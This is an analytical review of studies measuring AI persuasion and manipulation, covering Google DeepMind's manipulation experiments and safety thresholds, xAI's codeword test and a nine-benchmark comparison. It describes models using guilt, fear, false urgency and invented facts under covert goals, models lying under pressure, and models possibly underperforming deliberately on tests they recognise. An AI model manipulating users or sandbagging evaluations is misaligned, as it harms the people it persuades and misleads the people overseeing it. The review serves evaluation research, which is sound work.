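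Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' lead mainly to the number of claims they made. At full speed, the models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. If accuracy were what persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have accounted for more of the differences than the total number did.

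Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Those whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, so that feeling is not evidence that a model has informed someone well.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. That made them as persuasive as the slowed-down models, which made about twelve. The debaters' claims were evidently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or fitted them to what the other person had said. A writing teacher would recognise that as skill, but the final score doesn't distinguish it from making more claims.

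Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why extra claims persuade people, but their data can't separate them. Each claim may add a little weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one point that a particular person cares about. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are sensible ways to respond to evidence, as long as the evidence is true, but the third would let a model persuade people by adding claims that don't strengthen its case.

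Some evidence supports treating persuasiveness as a sign of good writing. In the Science study, facts and evidence worked better than storytelling or moral appeals, and most of the claims were accurate. In the quiz, the truth was easier to argue for than a falsehood. These findings, like Anthropic's results, count against the idea that models persuade mainly through emotional tricks.

Good informative writing also requires choosing what to include. An editor would normally cut an article with 37 claims down to the few that matter most, and would check those. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the speed and length of the models' responses, participants rated the models' arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale. Apparently, people judge an argument to be strong partly because it is long and delivered quickly. Training a model to raise either its persuasion score or its ratings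 for argument strength could therefore lead to longer answers and more errors.

The effects can extend from opinions to behavior. In a final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, using concrete facts about what donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21 pence over a control conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years increased it by 7 pence. A charity could fairly call this effective fundraising if the facts were right, but a fake charity could use the same method with invented facts, and these results give little reason to expect donors to notice.

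Most of the influence faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, 1.9 of the models' original 12.9 points remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people were invited to donate again, about four and a half months after the first invitation, neither the models' nor the humans' earlier persuasion showed an effect. An effect of about two points might still matter in a close vote, but it is weaker evidence of lasting understanding.

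A developer that wants to present persuasiveness as a merit could use the quiz-takers' test to measure whether people know more afterwards. For political topics, researchers could fix the number of claims, for example at ten, and vary how many are true. If people changed their views just as much when half of the claims were false, the score would measure how much a model asserts, and a careful writer would score no higher for checking facts.

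## Google DeepMind's tests for harmful manipulation

Fact-checking can catch false arguments, but it would often miss manipulation through guilt, fear or pressure. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, tries to detect these techniques directly. In September 2025 it added manipulation, rather than persuasion in general, to the risks in its safety framework. In March 2026 it published nine experiments on the subject.

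### Harm from the attempt and harm from the result

Akbulut and colleagues, who ran the experiments, distinguish two ways manipulation can harm someone. Process harm comes from the attempt itself, because the manipulator tries to get around the other person's judgement. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests.

A chatbot that tries to shame a woman into donating to a charity causes a process harm even if she refuses. If she gives away money she needed for rent, she also suffers an outcome harm. A chatbot that openly asked for a donation and accurately described the charity's results would cause no process harm, even if she later regretted the gift.

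Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm by propensity, the frequency of manipulative techniques. They use efficacy, the change in people's beliefs and behaviour, only as a proxy for outcome harm, because they could not ethically cause real harm. A participant who changes her mind about high-speed rail, for example, is no worse off.

### A threshold without numbers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would likely result in severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

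Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and doesn't define "substantially" with a number. The figures in Anthropic's tiers for manipulation mostly describe how much of a campaign a model can run, not how many people it convinces.

Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security against theft for a model at this level, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's criteria also give priority to immediate harms, but Google DeepMind treated the slower pace only as a reason for lighter security and kept testing for manipulation.

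The April update of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the wording of the threshold and recommends slightly stronger security. It also introduces lower warning levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover weapons and models that might escape human control, but not manipulation. A model that helped scammers on a moderate scale could therefore stay below every manipulation level in the framework.

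Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as one for "persuasiveness". That loses the distinction Google DeepMind was trying to make, but it fairly describes the test for whether a model has reached the threshold.

### What decided the result for Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold. The main evidence is an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read cards with common arguments on the topic. On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did. The two models did not differ significantly.

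Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. This didn't affect the outcome of the assessment, because Google DeepMind relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model is near the threshold. That approach is consistent with the framework's focus on severe consequences. But it means that each new model could use manipulative techniques more often than the last without getting closer to the threshold, as long as it was no more effective at changing minds.

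The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest increase in efficacy. If half of the 421 people talked with each model and about 40% signed a petition, the models would have had to differ by roughly nine percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. The company describes only two behaviours, signing petitions and donating to a cause, which suggests that the experiment covered only public policy. In the larger study, the same model's advantage over the cards was much greater in finance.

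Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This is evidence of how readily the model produces such responses, rather than how well it can manipulate people.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses a newer model under the framework. Its chapter on weapons includes a check for whether the model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Manipulation tests need the same check, since a model that recognised a persuasion experiment could deliberately be less persuasive.

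### Nine experiments in three countries

For the March 2026 study, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. They ran one experiment for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three subjects:

- *Public policy*: participants considered a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition or, in India, replacing farm subsidies with cash payments.
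- *Finance*: they divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the UK, between a steady fund and a risky one.
- *Health*: they compared two invented supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works fast but can leave people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then learned more about the subject in one of three ways. Some talked with a model told to covertly win them over to one side using manipulative techniques. Others talked with a model that had the same covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest used no AI and turned over cards with arguments favouring one side.

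The cards were also one-sided, so the study measures how much more persuasive a conversation is than a one-sided card. No group read neutral material, so the study can't show the full effect of talking with the model.

The researchers then asked for participants' opinions again. For people who had leaned the other way, they counted a flip if the new answer crossed the midpoint of the scale. For people who were neutral or already agreed, they counted a stronger belief if the answer moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. These rules are simple but crude, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip while a move from 5 to 45 doesn't count.

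Finally, participants could act on their opinion, first by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and then with money. They could donate part of a £3 bonus, stake an extra £1 on their investment strategy, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements didn't exist. This is a tougher test than a questionnaire because they believed they were giving up real money.

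To protect the cover story, the researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window. This also kept participants from looking things up, which is an obvious defence against manipulation.

### Finance and health

The percentages in this table follow from the study's published counts.

| Subject | Outcome | Told to manipulate | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
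| Public policy | Stronger belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Public policy | Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Flipped belief | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance | Stronger belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance | Staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Flipped belief | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health | Stronger belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 327 people flipped after talking with the model told to manipulate and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. With the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.44. The share of people who flipped didn't quite double, though the odds ratio might suggest that the model was more than three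 times as persuasive as the cards.

The model's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health, where the cards themselves worked much better. The health cards strengthened belief in 58% of people, compared with 17% for the finance cards. When the model was told to manipulate, more people strengthened their belief after talking with it about health than about finance, so its small advantage in health doesn't necessarily mean that people are harder to manipulate about their health. The health cards were reviews from a focus group, with lines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have been more appealing.

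They also suggest that talking with the model let people engage more deeply with the technical details of investing. If so, part of the largest effect in the study came from good teaching. For example, someone might ask how spreading money across 500 companies reduces risk, get a correct answer and move her money to the steady fund. She would have good reasons for changing her mind, but the efficacy measure would still count her as a success for the model.

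Participants seem to have had worse conversations about health than about finance or public policy. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the model with only a covert goal at 2.78 for knowledge in health, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in public policy. For helpfulness, they rated it 2.71, compared with 3.90 and 4.25. They also found it more repetitive in health. The researchers think its safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information it had. It also had few real facts to add because the supplements were fictional.

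A dull and poorly informed adviser will probably convince fewer people, whether or not it is trying to manipulate them. The low health figures are therefore weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is safe on that subject, since a more engaging version might be much more persuasive. Participants' ratings don't reveal manipulation either. In health, participants rated the model more helpful when it was told to manipulate (3.16) than when it was not (2.71).

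Results also varied by country. Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to commit to action in policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings about AI manipulation in one region may not hold in another. That caution is sensible, but some of the variation may have nothing to do with AI, because the comparison combines people who talked with the model and people who read the cards, and the policy questions differed by country.

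### Three times the cues, about the same effect

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model read the responses and look for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger
- "othering and maligning", which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- making people doubt the information around them, such as the news
- making people doubt their own perception or memory
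- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model told to manipulate used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its responses, and the model with only a covert goal did so in 8.8%. If every response had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, a five-response conversation would have a 37% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). At 30.3%, the chance would be 84%. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. But many people in the covert-goal group must still have seen a cue, so the study compares a higher rate of manipulation with a lower one rather than with none.

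Despite the extra cues, efficacy did not differ significantly between the two versions of the model in nine of the twelve comparisons (three subjects, four outcomes each). Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues doesn't necessarily make manipulation more successful, and that developers should measure propensity and efficacy separately.

The second conclusion is sound, but the first needs more caution. For flipped beliefs on public policy, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the instruction to manipulate could have lowered the rate by as much as three points or raised it by as much as nine. The model told to manipulate also did at least as well as the other on all twelve measures, though these aren't independent, because the same people appear in several of them.

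The researchers also counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the judging model only on that subject. The three significant differences all came from finance and health, so the study has no cue counts for the conversations that produced them. The largest gap was in health, where 55% of people flipped with the model told to manipulate and 41% with the other.

Among individual cues, appeals to fear or guilt were linked to less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning others and sowing doubt about people's surroundings were linked to more change in belief. This doesn't show that fear and guilt backfire, because a model might try them mostly on people who are already resisting. The resistance would then explain both the appeal and its failure. The researchers present these links as exploratory and didn't correct for the number they tested. An experiment could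 test whether the appeals backfire by randomly assigning the model to use fear, guilt or neither.

### Can a cue count identify manipulation?

The efficacy measure includes every change of mind, so this study can separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion only as well as the cue count does.

The judging model was right on 94.8% of clear examples labelled by experts. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched ordinary people's labels only 57.3% of the time. Experts then labelled a small sample. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they agreed with the judge at 0.15 and with ordinary people at −0.05. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is closer to the experts than ordinary people are, which is true, but 0.15 is still close to chance.

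The judge's errors matter more for the exact rates than for the difference between them. If three in ten of its findings were wrong in both groups, the rates would fall to about 21% and 6%, which is still a wide gap. The count is good evidence that instructions to manipulate had an effect, but it doesn't reliably identify which sentences were manipulative.

The list of cues also leaves out much of what the large persuasion experiments found. It has no general category for made-up statistics or for true facts chosen to mislead. If a model calmly stated a made-up figure for the cost of a railway, its answer might not match any of the eight cues, even though the researchers define manipulation to include misrepresenting information.

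The judge can also count a legitimate argument as a manipulative cue. One of the American policy questions was whether the government should stop funding public broadcasters. A model arguing for ending the funding would naturally question whether the broadcasters are impartial, and the judge could record that as sowing doubt about the news. Whether the doubt is manipulative depends on the evidence for it, which a judge can't assess from the wording alone.

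Both versions of the model also had a hidden goal. In the finance task, participants thought they were testing an investment platform and had no reason to suspect that its adviser had already chosen a fund for them. Akbulut and colleagues write that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. By that standard, even conversations with no manipulative cues were not fully honest.

Even a perfect count of manipulative cues couldn't show how much of the change in belief came from manipulation. If 30% of responses contain a cue, manipulation didn't necessarily cause 30% of the persuasion. The cue might have changed the participant's mind, or the participant might have ignored it and responded to a good argument in the next sentence. It could help to add a fourth group, whose model announced which side it was on and used only accurate, fairly chosen evidence. The difference in belief change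 between this group and the manipulative model's group would be an estimate of what manipulation adds.

Cue counts are more useful for comparing models or instructions. In simulated conversations about policy, cues appeared in 1.9% of responses when the model's task was to help the user decide, 22.3% when it had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. The increase from 1.9% to 22.3% is a warning for any company that gives a chatbot a product to promote. The simulations produced more than twice as many cues as conversations with real people, so a developer that tests only with simulated users may get a misleading rate.

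The study covers only harm to the person in the conversation. It doesn't test the use of a model to write propaganda, which Anthropic's simulated campaigns do address. It also leaves out companionship and romance, where a model would have months to gain someone's trust.

### The European code and other developers

Google DeepMind defines manipulation by its method, whereas the European Union's AI Act puts more weight on the result. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

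The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This risk covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The code's definition is broader than Google DeepMind's because it includes persuasion and personalised targeting as well as deception. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to assess this risk for their most advanced models, decide whether it is acceptable, reduce it if it isn't, and report to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't prescribe a test for manipulation, so developers can use very different ones.

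xAI, which develops the Grok models, uses one of the simplest. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation, which warns that models with superhuman skill at manipulating beliefs could power large disinformation campaigns. The only test in that section is MakeMeSay, OpenAI's codeword game. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against an older and smaller Grok model, down from 13% for Grok 4.

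xAI calls the game "a particularly simple manipulation benchmark" and infers from the poor result that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. This would follow if the game were an easier version of the same task, as someone who can't swim one length can't swim fifty. But OpenAI's deep research tool did badly at the codeword game and well at MakeMePay, so a low score in one doesn't rule out skill at other kinds of manipulation.

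Another result in the same card is more relevant, although xAI lists it under loss of control. In a test that pressures a model to lie, Grok 4.20 contradicted its own stated beliefs on 27% of the questions, compared with 43% for Grok 4. A model that lies under pressure might also lie for a customer who wants to mislead the public.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, examines whether models from several developers will try to persuade someone of harmful or conspiratorial ideas when asked. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested tried in about a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. Among newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, while Gemini had become worse. Google DeepMind's efficacy experiments can't detect such changes in willingness, because they instruct the model to persuade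 and measure what happens when it does.

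## Nine persuasion tests run on the same fifteen models

Google DeepMind tests manipulation on people, Anthropic tests it in simulated campaigns, and xAI uses a word game. A developer's choice of test would hardly matter if all such tests ranked models in roughly the same order. In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues checked whether they do by running nine published tests on the same fifteen models. None of the nine needs human participants.

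There is no standard measure of persuasiveness to check the tests against, so the researchers asked whether the tests agree with each other. Agreement wouldn't prove that the tests measure persuasion, because they could all share the same fault. But if reliable tests disagree, they can't all be measuring the same thing.

### One setup for nine tests

The tests come mainly from Dementaviciute's earlier review, *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026), which describes 30 automated methods from 27 papers. The researchers left out methods whose code wasn't public or was hard to get working, and tournaments, where a model's score depends on which other models take part. The fifteen models range from small ones, such as Llama 3.2 3B, to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

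GPT-4.1 mini plays the persuadee in every test that needs one, and GPT-4o judges. In three of the original tests, each model played its own persuadee, so a model could score well partly because it was easy to persuade.

| Test | What the model has to do | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite Text | Make a short human text more persuasive | A program trained on human judgements |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two debate arguments | A judge's comparison with a text by GPT-4 |
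| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | The persuadee's support, before and after |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | The persuadee's intentions, before and after |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into something harmless | A judge's rating of the attempt |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a wrong answer | Whether the persuadee then gives that answer |
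| MakeMePay | Play a con artist who asks for money | The average donation |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a secret codeword | The share of games won |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | How many of the other debaters adopt it |

Dementaviciute and colleagues class the first five as rational persuasion and the other four as manipulation. Three examples show how different the tasks are.

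Rewrite Text, by Pauli and colleagues, is the closest of the nine to a test of writing. It doesn't include anyone to persuade, so it can't detect a change of opinion.

In Subjective Opinion, the model must make an argument about a claim in a discussion with the persuadee, which rates its support for the claim on a five-point scale before and after. The score is the change in the rating as a share of the largest possible change.

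The False Claim task requires deception, whereas a model can do well at the other two tasks without making a false statement. The model gets a question and a wrong answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and writes a paragraph of misleading evidence. The persuadee reads the paragraph and answers the question.

### How to compare two rankings

The scores come in different units, such as dollars and win rates, so the researchers compared the order in which each test ranks the models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when one is no help in predicting the other. If there are no ties among n models, the formula is

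ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a writing test ranks five models in the order A, B, C, D, E, and an argument test ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four models differ by one place, so the squared differences in rank sum to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Now suppose a manipulation test ranks them B, C, D, E, A, because A refuses to take part. A has moved four places and the others one place each, so the squared rank differences sum to 16 + 4 = 20, and ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. One refusal has removed the whole correlation, even though the other four models are still in the same order.

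### Steady rankings that disagree

To check that each test gives stable results, the researchers randomly split its items into two halves and compared the models' scores on them. Eight tests were reliable, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. The ninth, Mislead Debate, was not reliable, largely because the researchers had limited the length of each message. They therefore left it out of most of the analysis.

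The average correlation between pairs of the eight reliable tests is only 0.25, and no pair exceeds 0.73. Correcting for measurement noise raises the average to 0.29. Each of these tests therefore ranks the models consistently, but the order differs from test to test. Seven of the fifteen models rank first on at least one of the nine tests.

The five rational persuasion tests agree moderately with one another, at 0.56 on average. The three reliable manipulation tests don't agree with one another (0.03) or with the rational ones (0.06).

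This division is less certain than the low overall average. The three manipulation tests form only three pairs. The researchers also tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, for example by topic or by length of conversation, and the best of eighteen can look good by luck. Grouping the tests at random would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, but 39% after allowing for all eighteen attempts. Benign Request is also hard to classify, because the request is harmless but the prompt offers the model fifteen manipulative strategies.

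Agreement between the tests is weakest for the most advanced models. The average correlation is 0.35 for the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines, apparently because most tests rank the smallest models near the bottom, and 0.00 for the five frontier models. The frontier figure is fragile because a single refusal can greatly change a ranking of only five models, as model A shows. It is still awkward for regulators, because the European code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models.

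Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found a similar lack of agreement when they tested manipulation alone. They put six models into invented situations. In one, the model sold a product and answered a buyer's factual questions, and the researchers counted misleading and false answers. In another, it argued for a false claim before a panel of model jurors. The model that was most manipulative in this debate was the least manipulative as a seller. Across the first five situations, the average correlation between the model rankings was 0.055.

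Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six models, since chance alone could easily shift the correlation between two situations by 0.4. The situations also cover very different behaviour. In one, a model's manipulation rate is the share of its tokens that it keeps out of a common fund. Keeping tokens is selfish but doesn't necessarily manipulate anyone.

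The tests provide better evidence that a model's honesty depends on the circumstances. Models acting as sellers misled buyers mainly when the product was defective, because an honest answer would have lost the sale. When models bargained over a shared resource, their honesty depended mainly on the penalty for lying. A developer that tested its model only as a seller of good products could wrongly conclude that the model is honest.

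### Persuasiveness or general capability?

Two tests may agree because both measure something other than persuasion. The obvious candidate is general capability, a model's overall performance on broad tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had raised this problem for safety tests in *Safetywashing*. They combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, then correlated it with the models' results on common safety tests. Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the correlation was 0.81. A developer could therefore engage in what Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing", training a larger model and announcing its higher safety scores as progress on safety, even if it had done nothing specifically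 to improve safety.

Some tests showed the opposite pattern. Ren and colleagues reversed the scale on tests of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so that a higher score meant a safer model. These scores had correlations with capability between −0.81 and −0.88, because models that know more in general also know more about dangerous subjects.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Safety benchmarks on the same subject, such as bias or refusal, often agreed only weakly. The most commonly reported score from one well-known bias benchmark ranked models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several sides. The same is probably true of persuasion.

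To apply Ren and colleagues' idea to persuasion, Dementaviciute and colleagues gave all fifteen models one test of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions, then averaged the results into a capability score. The table shows how closely each persuasion test's ranking follows that score.

| Test | Type | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Rational persuasion | 0.90 |
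| Rationale | Rational persuasion | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Rational persuasion | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Rational persuasion | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Manipulation | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Rational persuasion | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Manipulation | −0.57 |

With fifteen models, a random ranking would give a correlation between −0.52 and 0.52 about 95% of the time. The result for Benign Request could therefore be chance, and MakeMePay shows no sign of a link.

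The models' ranking on Subjective Opinion is closer to their ranking on the capability score than to their ranking on any other persuasion test. A developer that advertised a high Subjective Opinion score as evidence of a special skill at argument would therefore mostly be showing that its model is capable. Performance on the rewriting test could depend more on a separate skill, because the test's correlation with capability is 0.58, which means that capability accounts for about a third of the variation in the ranking (0.58² ≈ 0.34).

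Persuasion scores should rise with capability, because someone who knows more and follows the discussion better should argue better. A test of argument whose scores showed no such link would be suspect. The link becomes a problem when people treat agreement between two tests as evidence that both measure persuasiveness, since the tests could agree only because both reflect capability.

Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat, for example, correlate at 0.56, which looks like decent agreement. Their correlations with capability are 0.90 and 0.63. If capability were the only thing the two tests had in common, they should correlate at about 0.90 × 0.63 = 0.57, almost exactly what the researchers found. A partial correlation makes the comparison precise. It estimates how far two rankings would still agree among models of equal capability:

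partial correlation = (0.56 − 0.90 × 0.63) / √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.63²)) = −0.007 / 0.34 ≈ −0.02

The published figure, from unrounded numbers, is −0.01. What these two tests agree about is which models are more capable.

Controlling for capability can also reveal agreement between tests. False Claim and Reduce Meat correlate at −0.11, but more capable models tend to rank higher on one and lower on the other. After controlling for capability, the correlation is 0.39. Across all pairs of the eight tests, however, controlling for capability lowers the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

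According to OpenAI's o1 system card, success at MakeMeSay seems to go with intelligence. GPT-4.5 and deep research didn't fit that pattern, but these fifteen models fit it moderately well. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the three most capable models, refused to play, which probably lowered the correlation.

### Refusing to manipulate

Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay. It also refused nearly every conversation in MakeMePay, as did GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody. That is reasonable for describing how a model responds when asked to manipulate, but readers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model refused or tried and failed.

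Claude Fable 5.1 comes first or second on all but one of the rational persuasion tests, and last or second to last on each of the three reliable manipulation tests. The manipulation results alone could make it look like one of the weakest persuaders in the study.

Leaving out refused attempts raises the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34. A few cases account for most of the increase, and Claude Fable 5.1's refusal to play MakeMeSay accounts for more than half of it. A single refusal could plausibly have such a large effect, because if two tests ranked all fifteen models identically and the top model then refused one of them, the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.63.

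These figures cover only open refusals, but models can also decline a task by doing something else. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused the False Claim test outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Claude Fable 5.1 declined in one of these two ways 84% of the time, and LG's EXAONE 4.0.1 did so only 12% of the time. Models that declined more often tended to score lower (ρ = −0.81).

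When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the false claim, it persuaded the persuadee 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If its corrections misled nobody, its overall score would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that declined 12% of the time and otherwise succeeded at the median rate would score 0.88 × 0.63, or 55%. The overall scores make the second model look more dangerous, although GPT-5.6 Sol is much more persuasive when it argues for the false claim.

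The 91% may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage. The model might have corrected the most obvious falsehoods and argued for the more plausible ones, which would be easier to make anyone believe. A fairer comparison would use only the claims that every model agreed to support. Still, when the researchers counted only the paragraphs that argued as asked, False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from how willing the models were to argue for false claims, rather than how well they could do it.

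A low manipulation score can therefore reflect good conduct. Someone who asks for evidence that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is better served by a correction than by a convincing lie. But the model can still manipulate people if someone gets around its safeguards. Developers can measure this ability with "helpful-only" versions like Anthropic's, while outside researchers can usually test only the released version.

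### Measuring the attempt

Researchers can also directly measure a model's willingness to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, from harmless opinions to calls for violence. Another model then classified each reply as an attempt to persuade, a refusal or neither, regardless of whether the user changed their mind. Its labels matched human labels 84% of the time.

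Safeguards against helping with a crime didn't always extend to promoting one. On 100 clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o refused every request for direct help but tried to persuade the user in 59 cases. Several other models, including o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused almost all requests to persuade on the worst topics. FAR.AI's later figure, about a quarter for the most cautious model in August 2025, covers only four of the models.

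A model's willingness to attempt harmful persuasion can also depend on its reasoning setting. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Gemini 3 Pro attempted it about 90% of the time with reasoning set to low and about 25% with it set to high. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at either setting. Results from one configuration may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in another. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' study, only five of the eight models that can reason at length did so.

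A count of attempts has the opposite drawback to a success rate, because a weak attempt counts as much as a strong one. Kowal and colleagues considered grading the strength of attempts, but the labelling model couldn't make such fine distinctions. Their test can identify a model that agrees to argue for violence, but it doesn't measure how many people the argument would persuade.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests manipulation that nobody openly requests, which neither kind of test above covers. Thirteen models advised a simulated user on matters such as purchases and life plans, and each had an objective that the user couldn't see. A judge model scored the conversations for fifteen strategies, including flattery, invented facts and false urgency. Four of the five models with the highest general scores on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena also had the highest manipulation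 scores.

This is the reverse of False Claim, where more capable models scored lower, possibly because models can easily recognise and decline a request for misleading evidence, whereas an adviser can drift into flattery without being asked. GPT-5.4 was the exception among the five, with high general capability but much less manipulation. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that training can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative.

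### Models in place of people

All the persuadees in Dementaviciute and colleagues' study are models, and people may respond differently. When the researchers reran two of the tests with a Claude model as the persuadee, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83, so the results don't depend entirely on GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers could compare their judge's verdicts with human ones for only one test, Rationale, where the two agreed 77% of the time.

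Even changing the simulated person can reorder the models. Reduce Meat uses two characters, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the model rankings for the two correlate at −0.30. Models that did well with the easy character tended to do slightly worse with the hard one. Some of this is probably noise, because each model had only 40 conversations with each character. But the combined score averages the two, so it may not reflect how well a model did with either.

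Human judgement wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, people compared debates by 22 participants, some human and some models, and ranked the nine model versions as the most persuasive. The models ranked much lower when a program decided the winners by formal rules of debate.

The nine tests use the same persuadee and the same judge, so they share those models' quirks and probably agree more than they otherwise would. But using one persuadee can also make strong persuaders look alike, if GPT-4.1 mini is persuaded by all of them. Something like this happened in Benign Request, where the persuadee accepted almost every request when it had no instruction to resist.

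The researchers adapted all nine tests to the shared setup and didn't rerun any original test in full, so their findings apply to the adapted versions. One change clearly affected the results. When they removed the length limit from Mislead Debate and generated new answers, the models' new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the earlier one.

Nine tests are enough to show that the choice of test matters, but too few to establish why. The average correlation is also uncertain because only fifteen models were tested. For a different set of models, it could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.00 to 0.50, and even 0.50 would be too low for one test to replace another.

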